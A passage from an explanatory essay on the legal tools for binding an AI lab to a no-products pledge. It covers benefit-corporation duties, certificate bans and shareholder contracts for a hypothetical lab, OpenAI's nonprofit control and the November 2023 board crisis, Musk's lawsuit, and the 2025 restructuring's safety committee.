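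The false description may have been an oversight by xAI's lawyers, but it was awkward in a lawsuit that accused OpenAI of abandoning its public mission. The Future of Life Institute mentions no penalty or lawsuit over the change. At the 2026 trial of Musk's claims, Musk testified under questioning by OpenAI's lawyer that xAI was a for-profit business, Piedmont Exedra reported. His testimony did not show whether xAI was still a benefit corporation, because benefit corporations are also for-profit businesses.

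The Nevada Revised Statutes' *Benefit Corporations* supplies most of the answers to the five questions for xAI:

1. Rule: xAI had to pursue a general public benefit, and its directors had to consider workers, customers, the community and the environment as well as shareholders. They did not have to put any of these first. Nothing in the stated purpose restricted products.

2. Enforcer: a shareholder with 2% of any class of shares could sue on the company's behalf, as could any director. Nevada also lets a company authorise anyone else to sue by naming them in its articles or bylaws. A Nevada lab could use this to let a charity enforce its purpose without giving the charity any shares. Delaware's section 367 has no such option.

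3. Amendment: at least two-thirds of every class had to approve the exit, including classes that normally had no vote. If xAI followed the statute, it got those votes. A high threshold is little protection when nearly all the shareholders want the same thing.

4. Information: a benefit corporation must send its shareholders an annual report and post it on its website, including the board's opinion on whether the company failed to pursue its purpose. If xAI's financial year matched the calendar year, its first report was due at the end of April 2024, just before it gave up the status.

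5. Remedy: the company would not have owed damages for failing to create a public benefit, and neither would its directors. A court could have made the losing side pay the plaintiff's legal costs if the failure had no justification. Once xAI had validly left the form, it no longer had a public benefit duty for anyone to enforce in future.

### Writing a ban on products into the certificate

A founder can avoid the vagueness of a public purpose by limiting what the company has the power to do. Section 102 of Delaware's company law, as reprinted in the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act To Amend Title 8 Of The Delaware Code* (2020), allows a certificate of incorporation to include provisions "limiting and regulating the powers of the corporation". Most founders leave these powers as wide as possible because they do not know what business they will be in five years later, but the founder of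 a research-only lab has a reason to limit them.

Larkfield's certificate might contain this article:

> Until the Release Date, the Corporation shall not, directly or through any entity it controls, give anyone outside the Corporation access to an AI model or to a service that uses one, whether or not for payment. This Article does not forbid confidential access solely for safety testing. The Release Date is the day the Review Panel certifies in writing that a model has passed the tests in Schedule A. No amendment, merger, conversion or sale of substantially all assets may remove or avoid this Article without the votes of 85% of the shares of each class.

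The article avoids the word "product" to prevent disputes over whether a free trial counts as one. It also covers subsidiaries, since Larkfield could otherwise set up a second company to run the chatbot. Section 102 lets a certificate's terms depend on outside facts, including another body's decision, if the certificate clearly explains how those facts affect its terms. An independent panel can therefore decide when the ban ends.

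The tests in Schedule A would be the hardest part to write. Sutskever said in 2024 that he had no definitive answer on how to test for a safe superintelligence, and a court could not supply one. If the tests were too vague, the panel would in effect decide alone, and the strength of the ban would depend on who appointed the panel's members.

### What a court could do about a breach

Lawyers call an act outside a company's powers *ultra vires*. Section 124 of Delaware's company law sets out who can object to one. Any shareholder can ask a court to stop the act. The company, or shareholders acting for it, can sue directors and officers for losses from the act. Delaware's attorney general can ask a court to stop the unauthorised business or dissolve the company.

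The section sets no minimum shareholding for asking a court to stop the company. Suppose a Larkfield engineer who owns ten shares learns in May that the chatbot will launch in June. She could not sue over the balancing duty, because that suit requires 2% of the shares, but she could ask the Delaware Court of Chancery to enforce the ban. The judge would compare the planned launch with the article. The directors could not win by showing that they had weighed the launch carefully, because under the certificate the choice would no longer be theirs.

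If Larkfield had already signed a contract with a customer, the court could cancel it, as long as all its parties were before the court and cancellation was fair. The court could order compensation for the customer's losses but not for the profits the customer had expected.

The engineer would need to act before the launch. Under section 124, a sale is not invalid merely because the company lacked the power to make it, so early customers could keep what they had bought. If Larkfield had published the model's weights, no court order could recover every copy. Suing the directors for damages afterwards would achieve little if the chatbot had made money, because the company would have no loss to recover.

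The ban would not give the public a right to sue either. An outsider could write to the attorney general, who might not want to spend public money enforcing a private company's certificate. The article also would not require Larkfield to warn anyone of a planned launch. The engineer in the example heard about the launch through her job, but an outside shareholder might not learn of it until customers were using the chatbot.

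### Keeping the ban from being repealed

Section 242 contains the usual procedure for amending a certificate. If Larkfield's article lacked its last sentence, the board and a bare majority of shareholders could use that procedure to delete the article and then lawfully launch the chatbot.

Section 102 allows the certificate to require a higher vote, and under section 242 shareholders need at least the same vote to repeal that requirement. The article also has to cover mergers. Otherwise Larkfield could merge into a new company whose certificate contained no ban, and Larkfield's shareholders might approve the merger by an ordinary majority. For benefit corporations, Nevada addresses this risk by applying its two-thirds vote to mergers that would end a company's benefit status and to unusual sales of nearly all its property.

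New investment can weaken even an 85% requirement. Suppose Larkfield has 100 shares with one vote each and its founder owns 20. The other shareholders hold only 80% of the votes, so they cannot repeal the ban without her. If Larkfield then sells 50 new shares to other investors, her stake falls to 13.3%, and the other shareholders, with 86.7% of the votes, can repeal the ban without her.

The words "of each class" guard against this if someone who supports the pledge holds a class that the company cannot enlarge without the holder's consent. The article has to include them because section 242 gives a class its own vote mainly when an amendment would harm that class's particular rights or change the number or face value of its shares. A general ban on products is not a right of any one class. The risk is that the holder of a very small class could keep the ban in force after everyone else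 had honestly concluded that an early release would be safer.

### A contract with a shareholder

Larkfield could make the same promise by contract. Section 122(18) of Delaware's company law lets a company agree with current or future shareholders not to take certain actions, or to take them only with a named person's consent. In February 2024 the Delaware Court of Chancery struck down parts of an agreement that gave the founder of Moelis & Company, an investment bank, approval rights over much of what its board did. The legislature responded within months by adding this section.

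Larkfield could sell one share to a charity and promise the charity in writing that it would release no models. The charity would then have a contract to sue on, unlike the readers of the founder's blog. It would ask the court to stop a launch rather than award damages, since it would struggle to show that the launch had cost it any money. The other shareholders could not remove the promise by a vote.

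The contract cannot override the certificate or contain a term that the certificate could not lawfully include. Larkfield would not have to file it with the state, so the public might never know about it. The charity could also agree to cancel it, perhaps in return for a large donation. A founder would be better protected by putting the ban in both documents, because removing it would then require the shareholders to repeal the article and the charity to give up the contract.

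## OpenAI from 2015 to 2024: control by a nonprofit board

A founder who wants a charity to guard her pledge can put the charity in control of the company, which goes further than signing a contract with it. OpenAI did this in 2019, when the original nonprofit created a for-profit company and kept the power to direct it.

OpenAI started in 2015 as a research lab with no products, and by the end of 2022 it had released ChatGPT. No known legal rule barred it from launching a product during that time. The nonprofit's directors could have blocked a launch, but when they used their power to fire the chief executive in November 2023, they had to reinstate him within five days.

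### What the founders put in writing

OpenAI (2015) introduced itself as a nonprofit that would work for humanity's benefit, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". It would strongly encourage its researchers to publish and share any patents with the world. But the founders did not promise to stay out of the market, and they expected to work with companies "to research and deploy new technologies", which leaves room for products.

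OpenAI came closer to a product-free pledge when it applied for tax exemption. It told the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax authority, that it "does not plan to play any role in developing commercial products or equipment", according to ABC News' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*. It also indicated that it had no plans for joint ventures with for-profit businesses. These answers described its plans at the time but did not bind it to them. The IRS can withdraw an exemption from an organisation that stops serving a charitable purpose, but a charity can charge for what it provides, as hospitals and universities do, without losing its exemption.

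The certificate of incorporation had more legal weight. OpenAI filed it in Delaware on 8 December 2015, three days before the public launch. It set OpenAI up as a non-stock corporation, which has no shareholders. FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, a January 2026 ruling in Elon Musk's lawsuit, quotes OpenAI's purpose as funding "research, development and distribution of technology related to artificial intelligence". The certificate also said OpenAI would "seek to open source" its technology for the public benefit and would not operate for anyone's private gain.

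These terms would have stopped OpenAI from paying dividends to its founders, but probably not from selling a chatbot and spending the income on research, because a sale is one way to distribute technology.

### The OpenAI Charter and its promise to stop competing

In April 2018 OpenAI published the OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles separate from its certificate of incorporation. The Charter concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. It states that OpenAI's primary fiduciary duty is to humanity.

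The Charter's most unusual promise is the stop-and-assist clause. If another project that shared OpenAI's values and took safety seriously came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and help it. The Charter gives a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger and leaves the details to case-by-case agreements.

Like a product-free pledge, the clause is a promise to give up a commercial opportunity for safety, and it has similar weaknesses. OpenAI itself would decide whether a rival shared its values and how close that rival was. Neither the rival nor the public had a contract to enforce. OpenAI had not invoked the clause by 2024.

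The Charter gained some legal force in 2019, when investors and employees in the new for-profit company signed agreements stating that the company's obligation to the Charter came first, even if they lost some or all of their financial stake. These agreements would help directors who followed the Charter and then faced a complaint from an investor, but they did not give anyone a way to make the directors follow it.

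### Why the nonprofit went looking for investors

In 2015, the founders and other backers committed $1 billion, and OpenAI expected to spend only "a tiny fraction" of it in the next few years. OpenAI collected much less than was promised, about $130 million (13%) until 2019 according to EncycloReader, an online encyclopedia and so a weak source. Musk gave about $38 million between 2016 and 2020, including $12.7 million for office rent.

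By 2017 the founders had concluded that AGI would need far more capital than donors would provide. Musk proposed attaching OpenAI to his car company, Tesla, which would serve as OpenAI's "cash cow". Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever seemed to prefer a for-profit affiliate. That September Musk told them he would stop funding OpenAI unless they firmly committed to staying with the nonprofit. Altman replied that he was still enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure, and Brockman also reassured him.

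In private notes that came out in the lawsuit, Brockman wrote in November 2017 that he did not want to say they were committed to the nonprofit, because if they became a for-profit benefit corporation three months later, "then it was a lie". Musk left the board in February 2018 but kept contributing to OpenAI's rent until September 2020.

### How the capped-profit company worked

In March 2019 OpenAI announced OpenAI LP, a limited partnership that it called a "capped-profit" company (OpenAI, 2019). In a limited partnership, a general partner runs the business and the limited partners supply money in return for a share of the profits. The nonprofit controlled the general partner. Investors and employees were limited partners, so they could earn money but could not appoint the board.

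The nonprofit then moved all its employees and "substantially all" of its intellectual property into the new company, according to testimony cited in the ruling that FindLaw published. The nonprofit no longer employed the researchers, so its influence depended on its control of the company.

Two rules were meant to keep the directors independent. Only a minority of them could hold a financial stake in the partnership at one time. When the investors' interests might conflict with the mission, only directors without a stake could vote. OpenAI also put the warning to investors in large purple boxes at the start of their paperwork. Altman told Musk that month that investors understood they "should never expect a profit".

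The cap limited what each investor could take out. For the first round it was 100 times the investment, so someone who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion, and the nonprofit would own any further returns. OpenAI expected to offer lower multiples in later rounds. The terms of Microsoft's investments, as the court ruling gives them, fit that expectation:

| Date | Microsoft's investment | Most it could take out | Multiple |
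|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | $1 billion | $20 billion | 20 |
| March 2021 | $2 billion | $12 billion | 6 |
| January 2023 | $10 billion | $60 billion, rising 20% a year from January 2025 | 6 at first |

The profit limit on the 2023 investment grew by 20% a year, a rate that doubles it in a little under four years. If OpenAI's profits came slowly, they might never reach it. An OpenAI witness put the partnership's overall profit cap "north of $250 billion", and the nonprofit would receive its residual share only after the company reached that cap. Musk called the cap illusory.

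How a profit cap works matters more to a pledge to release no products than the size of the cap. The cap limits how much investors can earn, but not how soon the company can start making a profit. Below the cap, OpenAI's investors gained from extra profit just as they would have in an ordinary company.

### From "not commercial products" to ChatGPT

When OpenAI announced the partnership, it still described itself as a research lab. It thought it could build the most value "by focusing exclusively on developing new AI technologies, not commercial products", and hoped to work out how to make a return only after it had created safe AGI. Brockman and Sutskever signed the post, five years before Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence Inc. The statement was close to that company's pledge, although OpenAI qualified it with "today" and "we hope".

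Four months later, in July 2019, OpenAI gave Microsoft an exclusive one-year licence to commercialise one of its models, and OpenAI could not make that model open source during the year. The nonprofit was a party to the agreement. Nothing in the certificate clearly prevented this, since OpenAI had promised only to "seek" to open source its work. The licence was harder to reconcile with OpenAI's statement on an early mission page that it would "not keep information private for private benefit".

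OpenAI amended the purpose in its certificate in April 2020. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, a later appeal to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, quotes the new wording: "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". This purpose is so broad that a board can defend a product as a way to spread the benefits or pay for research. A spokesperson later told ABC News that OpenAI saw products, many of them free, as the best way to pursue its mission.

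In June 2020 OpenAI launched its first commercial product, an application programming interface (API) that let other companies build its language models into their own software. The nonprofit's board had the authority to stop the launch, but no outside body had to approve it. That September, after reports that Microsoft had exclusively licensed GPT-3, the model behind the API, Musk said publicly that this seemed "like the opposite of open".

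OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and more than 100 million people signed up within two months, according to Fan and Nguyen. Helen Toner, then a director of the nonprofit, said on a podcast in May 2024 that management had not told the board in advance and that the directors learned of the launch on Twitter. If so, the directors, who had the legal power to stop the launch, had no chance to discuss it first.

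Management had already considered taking that power away. In February 2022 Altman shared plans with Microsoft to restructure OpenAI, partly to remove the nonprofit from "formal control". OpenAI restructured in 2025, but the nonprofit kept a controlling role.

### Five days in November 2023

On the morning of 17 November 2023 the nonprofit had six directors: Altman, Brockman, Sutskever, Toner, Adam D'Angelo and Tasha McCauley. Because the nonprofit had no shareholders, nobody outside the board could vote the directors out. Microsoft had agreed to invest $13 billion but had no seat. Four directors were a majority, and a majority could dismiss the chief executive. Fan and Nguyen give the sequence of events:

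- Friday 17 November: the board dismissed Altman without Brockman at the meeting. Its stated reason was that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board". It made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. It also removed Brockman as chairman but kept him as OpenAI's president, and he resigned that day.
- Saturday 18 November: press reports claimed that the board wanted both men back because of pressure from investors and employees.
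- Sunday 19 November: the board appointed a second interim chief executive, Emmett Shear, who had run the streaming service Twitch. Murati returned to her old job.
- Monday 20 November: Microsoft announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research lab there. Nearly 670 of OpenAI's 700 employees signed a letter threatening to join them unless the board reinstated both men and resigned. Microsoft, they wrote, had assured them that it had jobs for everyone.
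- Tuesday 21 November: late in the evening, OpenAI announced an agreement in principle for Altman's return.
- Wednesday 22 November: Altman and Brockman were back as chief executive and president, without board seats. The new board consisted of Bret Taylor, a former chairman of Twitter; Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary; and D'Angelo.

D'Angelo was the only director to keep his seat. Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman, signed the employees' letter. Altman later rejoined the board.

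The directors controlled the company and its intellectual property throughout. No court overruled them, and the revolt did not depend on a claim that they had exceeded their powers. But they could not make the researchers stay, and California law voids most non-compete agreements. Microsoft already supplied OpenAI's computing power and had licences to its technology. If 96% of the staff had moved to Microsoft, the nonprofit would have controlled a company with hardly anyone to run it.

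The employees also held shares of the future profits, which would be worth little if the company fell apart. They had agreed in writing that the mission came before those profits, but this didn't oblige them to work for a board they distrusted.

The best defence of the directors is that a part-time board depends on its chief executive for most of its information. If he is not honest with them, they cannot supervise him and must dismiss him. Toner later accused Altman of withholding information and giving the board inaccurate accounts of the company's safety processes.

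The employees argued in their letter that the way the directors acted had endangered the company's work and undermined its mission. Their complaint was reasonable, because the board gave the public one sentence about candour with no examples and went through two interim chief executives in three days. The employees also rejected the argument that OpenAI was moving too fast to consider safety.

One source in Fan and Nguyen's account traced Altman's dismissal to a split in which Altman and Brockman favoured commercialisation and Sutskever's allies favoured the nonprofit mission. The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI, instead attributed it to a breakdown of trust, and not to worries about product safety or the pace of development. It found that the directors had acted within their discretion but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. OpenAI published only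 a summary of these findings, in March 2024, after most of the directors who had dismissed Altman had left the board.

The decision might have held if the directors had first lined up a successor whom the staff respected, explained their reasons and talked to Microsoft. But the employees would still have had their profit shares, and Microsoft could still have hired them. A board that tried to cancel a popular product would face the same pressures, and the lost revenue would be another argument against cancelling it.

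### Who can enforce a charity's purpose

The public is meant to benefit from a charity but usually cannot sue it, so the state attorney general acts on the public's behalf. OpenAI's nonprofit answered to the attorneys general of Delaware, where it was incorporated, and California, where it operated.

Until 1964, only the attorney general could enforce a charitable trust in California. That year the state's Supreme Court extended the right to trustees and others with a "special interest" in the trust, partly because one public office could not realistically police every charity.

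A 2005 case shows how a donor can qualify to sue. A foundation had paid for a professorship in heart and chest surgery at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). Under the terms of the gift, the professorship would move to another medical school if UCLA did not meet certain conditions. The foundation claimed that UCLA had failed to appoint a qualified person, and the court allowed the suit.

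The written terms of a gift can therefore decide the case. Suppose a donor gives Larkfield AI, the invented research-only lab, $5 million for its general work. She has probably made an ordinary gift and has nothing to enforce if Larkfield later launches a chatbot. If she and Larkfield instead sign an agreement that the money may fund only research the lab will never sell, she has a specific purpose that she can ask a court to enforce. A founder could seek such gifts to give outsiders a right to sue.

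An attorney general can sue without a restricted gift, but must decide that the case is worth bringing. *An Open Letter* argued that ending the nonprofit's control would exceed the powers in OpenAI's certificate of incorporation, and it asked the two attorneys general to intervene because enforcement depended mainly on them. California's attorney general declined to join Musk's lawsuit in April 2025, though both offices later negotiated conditions for the restructuring.

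### Musk's lawsuit

Musk sued OpenAI in federal court in August 2024. He claimed he had donated on the terms that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit and that its technology would be open source. Neither term banned products, so even a complete victory would not have settled whether a charity can break a promise to sell nothing.

Musk accused Altman, Brockman and OpenAI of breaching a charitable trust and unjustly enriching themselves, and he accused Microsoft of helping them. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reported that Musk wanted $150 billion in damages to go to a charitable trust and wanted the court to undo OpenAI's for-profit structure.

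OpenAI (2025) asked the court to reject the main claims without a trial. It argued that Musk had no standing to sue because his cash had reached OpenAI through intermediaries, mainly donor-advised funds. In these funds, a charity legally owns the money and the donor recommends where it should go. OpenAI also argued that Musk's gifts had created no trust and that he had filed some of his claims too late.

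In March 2025, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to block OpenAI's restructuring while Musk's lawsuit continued, because whether a trust existed was "a toss-up", according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. She wrote that if a trust did exist, the balance would tip towards Musk. Geeta Kohli Tewari, a law professor, told Fortune (2025) that a donor without a binding contract has no more control over a nonprofit's conversion than a parent has over a grown child's career.

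In January 2026 the judge sent the case to trial. She held that Musk had standing as a donor even though he had given through intermediaries. She found factual disputes over whether he had attached his two terms and when he should have realised that OpenAI was abandoning them. Altman had sent him a draft of the partnership's terms in August 2018 and a draft announcement in March 2019. But the judge saw no evidence that Altman had told him the details of the profit cap or told him that nearly all the nonprofit's assets had moved to the company.

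The January ruling is more useful to a future donor than the verdict is, because it shows that a large donor with emails about what he was promised can get to trial. But it is one trial judge's reading of California law, and an appeals court could disagree.

After three weeks of testimony, the jury deliberated for about two hours on 18 May 2026 and rejected Musk's claims as too late. It answered only the questions about time limits, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026). International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) gives the cut-off dates for the three claims as August 2021, November 2021 and August 2022. The verdict was advisory, but the judge accepted it at once and dismissed the claims.

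Musk announced that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. The judge suggested that an appeal would be hard to win, because timing was a question of fact and substantial evidence supported the jury's finding. The appeal to the same court that International Business Times reported that summer was by xAI, in a separate case about trade secrets.

### The mission in the tax filings

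American nonprofits describe their mission in an annual tax return, and the IRS can use the description when it judges whether they still deserve their exemption. Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI’s mission statement*, compared OpenAI's descriptions from 2016 to 2024:

| Filing for | Change in the wording | OpenAI's business at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Sets the goal of benefiting "humanity as a whole", free of any need for financial return, while openly sharing plans | Research funded by donations |
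| 2018 | Drops the promise to share plans and capabilities openly | Planning a for-profit company |
| 2020 | Drops "as a whole" | First commercial product |
| 2021 | Replaces helping the world build safe AI with a goal to "develop and responsibly deploy" it | Second Microsoft investment |
| 2022 | Adds that the AI should benefit humanity "safely" | ChatGPT |
| 2024 | Cuts the text to one sentence, without "safely" or the words about financial return | Seeking to restructure |

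OpenAI mostly changed the wording in its filings after its business had changed. It introduced the goal of deploying AI in its filing for the year after it launched the API. It kept the phrase "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" through the filing for 2023, although Microsoft had by then agreed to invest $13 billion. The phrase did not stop OpenAI from taking the money, and removing the phrase from the filing for 2024 did not by itself change the purpose in the certificate.

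Website wording is even easier to change. *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reproduced the launch statement on the day it came out, including the hope that AI would be as widely distributed "as is possible safely". OpenAI's own page now reads "as possible". Someone may have edited the page later, or the two versions may have differed from the start.

### The five questions for OpenAI, 2015 to 2024

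1. Rule: OpenAI had to serve a charitable purpose and avoid private gain. Its statements about commercial products were plans and hopes, and no known rule forbade a launch.

2. Enforcer: the nonprofit's directors could stop a product or dismiss the chief executive. The attorneys general of Delaware and California could act if OpenAI betrayed its charitable purpose. A donor could perhaps sue over a gift with specific terms, but investors had no right to enforce the mission.

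3. Amendment: with no shareholders to consult, the nonprofit's directors could rewrite the Charter and amend the certificate. They could not freely put charitable assets to a different use, because the attorneys general could object. The threat of a mass resignation changed the board itself in five days.

4. Information: the directors relied on management and, by Toner's account, heard about ChatGPT from Twitter. Donors and the public had the annual tax filings and whatever OpenAI chose to announce.

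5. Remedy: the board could replace the chief executive, and did so until the staff threatened to leave. An attorney general could ask a court to protect the charity's assets. A product launch did not in itself trigger any penalty or transfer of control.

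## OpenAI since the 2025 restructuring: conditions set by two attorneys general

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end its nonprofit's control of the business. A new public benefit corporation (PBC) would run OpenAI, and the nonprofit would become a minority shareholder that funded health care, education and science. The attorneys general of Delaware and California could object, and they negotiated with OpenAI for much of 2025. After the talks, the nonprofit had the power to appoint the company's directors and to halt the release of a model it thought unsafe, but it had neither requested nor received a rule against selling AI.

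In a May 2025 letter to California's attorney general, OpenAI (2025) announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. Not For Private Gain, a coalition of legal and AI-policy campaigners, argued that month that nonprofit control alone was not enough. Under the usual balancing duty of a public benefit corporation, directors would owe no primary duty to OpenAI's mission unless the certificate of incorporation imposed one.

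The final terms partly met that objection. They appear in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), an agreement with the nonprofit dated 27 October. Delaware issued a similar Statement of No Objection the next day. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the statement's main conditions.

### Class N shares and the power to remove directors

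The nonprofit is now called the OpenAI Foundation, and the business is OpenAI Group PBC. The Foundation holds all of the company's Class N shares, a special share class that carries the right to appoint every director. Only the Foundation's board can decide to give these shares up. While the Foundation holds them, the company needs its written approval to:

- change the company's stated mission or its governance guidelines
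- sell the company or a material part of its assets
- issue more Class N shares
- create other shares that can vote in the election of directors, apart from some Class B shares
- change the certificate or bylaws, including through a merger, in a way that hurts the Class N holder more than others

Both attorneys general described the Foundation's power to appoint directors as "sole", but not its power to remove them. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) traces the difference to the company's certificate of incorporation, which also lets shareholders remove a director by a two-thirds vote. Shareholders other than the Foundation cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. OpenAI's public account of its governance, *Our structure*, says only that the Foundation "can replace directors at any time".

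Shareholders would find this power hard to use against the Foundation's wishes. When the restructuring closed, the Foundation owned 26% of the company's equity, Microsoft owned about 27%, and employees and other investors owned 47%. If every share has one vote, removing a director whom the Foundation supported would have required the votes of 90% of the other shares, and Microsoft alone could have blocked the removal. The Foundation would also have chosen the replacement.

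The protection weakens as OpenAI sells new shares. Not For Private Gain (2026) estimated that a $122 billion funding round in March 2026 cut the Foundation's stake to about 22%, if all of that money bought new shares. Holders of 86% of the other shares could then remove a director. The company's board had nine directors in autumn 2026, so shareholders could have removed three of them in a year. Removing three would not give investors control, but a director who expects to lose her seat may hesitate to anger them.

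OpenAI's chief executive has become harder to dismiss. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026) reports an analysis by David Schizer, a Columbia law professor who testified for Elon Musk in his lawsuit against OpenAI. Under bylaws from October 2025, firing the chief executive requires the votes of two-thirds of the company's nonemployee directors. Previously, a simple majority of the nonprofit's board was enough, as in November 2023. Sam Altman is the only employee among the nine directors, so six of the other eight would have to agree. If fewer than six agreed, the Foundation could replace directors until it had six votes, but this would be slow and very public.

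### What the Foundation gained and gave up in money

The restructuring removed the caps on investors' profits and ended the nonprofit's right to everything above those caps. The nonprofit now owns ordinary shares, worth about $130 billion when the deal closed, and its share of the profits is the same however large they are.

Whether this was a good trade for the nonprofit depends on how much OpenAI eventually earns. In *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, the blogger thezvi cites an estimate by the columnist Matt Levine that the old caps would have let investors take about $272 billion in total. If OpenAI pays out $300 billion over its lifetime, the nonprofit would have received $28 billion under the caps, compared with $78 billion from a 26% stake. If OpenAI pays out $1 trillion, those figures become $728 billion and $260 billion. The nonprofit gets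 the same amount under both arrangements if the total payout is about $368 billion. These calculations leave out later share sales and the yearly growth of Microsoft's cap.

The title's accusation of theft therefore rests on OpenAI becoming one of the most profitable companies ever. OpenAI's leaders predicted that outcome and designed the caps for it. So far, the company loses money. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) gives an operating loss of $10.9 billion on revenue of $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026. Investors nonetheless valued OpenAI at $1.25 trillion that November, according to Sostav's *Выручка OpenAI в третьем квартале составила $10 млрд*. At that valuation, a 22% stake would be worth about $275 billion.

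The Foundation also received a warrant, a right to obtain more shares later. It pays out if OpenAI's share price is more than ten times higher after 15 years, which would take growth of nearly 17% a year. OpenAI has not disclosed how many shares the Foundation would get. Not For Private Gain warns that the warrant could make the Foundation favour speed over caution when it reviews a model. But the payout depends on the price at the end of the 15 years, so the Foundation would also lose out if an accident wrecked the company before then.

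A charity whose wealth consists of a lab's shares has its own financial reason to want products on the market, which is a problem if the lab has promised to sell nothing.

### The mission-only duty and the committee that applies it

On safety and security matters, OpenAI Group's certificate of incorporation lets directors consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. On other matters, such as prices, advertising or acquisitions, the ordinary PBC balancing duty applies. Not For Private Gain calls it regrettable that the stricter duty does not cover lobbying, where profit and the mission can also conflict.

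The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee is the main body applying the stricter duty. Its chair, Carnegie Mellon professor Zico Kolter, sits on the Foundation's board but not the company's. Under the memorandum, the committee can require safety measures "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems". It can do this even if a model meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds, so management cannot defeat a halt by pointing to good test results.

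A contract between the Foundation and the company also gives the committee a right to approve the company's actions on safety and security. OpenAI has not published that contract or the September 2024 board resolution that sets out the committee's authority, so outsiders do not know exactly which decisions count as "safety and security". Releasing a model that helps people write computer viruses clearly counts. A price war with a rival lab might also count if the committee believes that commercial racing leads to careless work, but the company could argue that this is ordinary business.

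The committee's authority over work inside the lab is also uncertain. The memorandum covers processes for "development and deployment", which suggests that the committee may intervene during training, but the only drastic step the memorandum names is halting a release. If the company disputed an order to stop a training run, the outcome would probably depend on the unpublished contract.

### What the attorneys general can do

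The Foundation must give California's attorney general at least 21 days' written notice before it agrees to a change of control, a new mission for the company, a material cut in the Class N rights, or a move of either headquarters out of California. The notice counts only if it includes all the material facts. The attorney general can hire experts to study the proposal at the Foundation's expense. Changes to the committee's authority also require advance notice, but with no fixed number of days.

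The memorandum gives the attorney general notice of these changes but no power to veto any of them, so the office would have to persuade a judge to stop them. Three weeks' notice is enough time to file a lawsuit if the office has followed events closely. To help it keep track, senior company staff must be available to meet the office every quarter, and members of a Foundation board committee twice a year.

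Disputes over the memorandum go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. OpenAI cannot withdraw from the agreement without the attorney general's written consent, which makes the agreement far more secure than a promise the board could repeal. But the memorandum sets no fine for a breach and transfers no shares or board seats, so the attorney general would have to ask the court for an order to enforce it.

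The attorneys general also keep their general powers over charities. Not For Private Gain argues that they could sue if the Foundation's directors failed to remove company directors who undermined the mission, or if the committee let the company release a dangerous model for commercial reasons. The second claim would be hard to prove without records of how the committee decided, and the coalition has urged both offices to demand such records at each major release.

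### How the result compares with the old structure

Not For Private Gain compared the outcome with both the earlier structure and the plan of December 2024:

| Matter | 2019 to October 2025 | Plan of December 2024 | Since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission comes before profit | On all matters | No | On safety and security only |
| Nonprofit's control | Over management of the business | None beyond a minority shareholder's votes | Appoints directors and can halt releases |
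| AGI | Reserved for the nonprofit to govern | No provision | No separate provision |
| OpenAI Charter's stop-and-assist clause | Yes | No provision | The company adopts the Charter as its principles |

The AGI row matters most for a pledge to hold back products. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology used to exclude AGI, so the nonprofit could in theory have decided never to commercialise it. The coalition reports that the nonprofit no longer has this option. The clause in the last row is weaker than it looks because it is not in the company's certificate of incorporation.

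OpenAI describes the new structure as the industry's strongest mission-focused governance. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, said it "requires primacy for safety and security". Not For Private Gain called the result a substantial improvement on the 2024 plan but still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission. Although thezvi was angry about the money, he thought the control rights were about as good as anyone could have hoped for, but doubted they would last.

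Much of this disagreement is about what to compare the deal with. The attorneys general preserved much of the authority that the nonprofit would have lost under the December 2024 plan, but it still lost the authority it had over most of the business under the 2019 structure. The nonprofit had never, as far as outsiders know, used that wider authority to stop a product, and it had no enforceable agreement with a regulator. Its new powers are narrower, but someone outside the company has a right to ask about them.

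Robert Weissman of Public Citizen, a consumer group, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because the nonprofit had never imposed its values on the business.

### Two delayed models and a committee without visible staff

Kolter gave a partial answer to Weissman in May 2026, when he testified at the trial of Musk's lawsuit. He said that the committee had "formally requested a delay of models" twice, and that many other times it had asked for more information before its final review, which also caused delays. He said nobody at OpenAI had resisted.

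His testimony is the best public evidence that the committee affects releases, because he was under oath and described specific acts. But in the passages that Not For Private Gain quotes, he did not say which models the committee delayed, for how long, or why. A company that accepts a two-week delay for extra tests might fight one that costs it a year of sales. The testimony also doesn't show what the committee would do if management pushed back, since by his account management never has.

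The committee's part-time directors supervise a company with thousands of employees. In its September 2026 review, Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the Foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. The Foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026, mainly to give out grants, and still had no chief executive. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the Foundation was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety".

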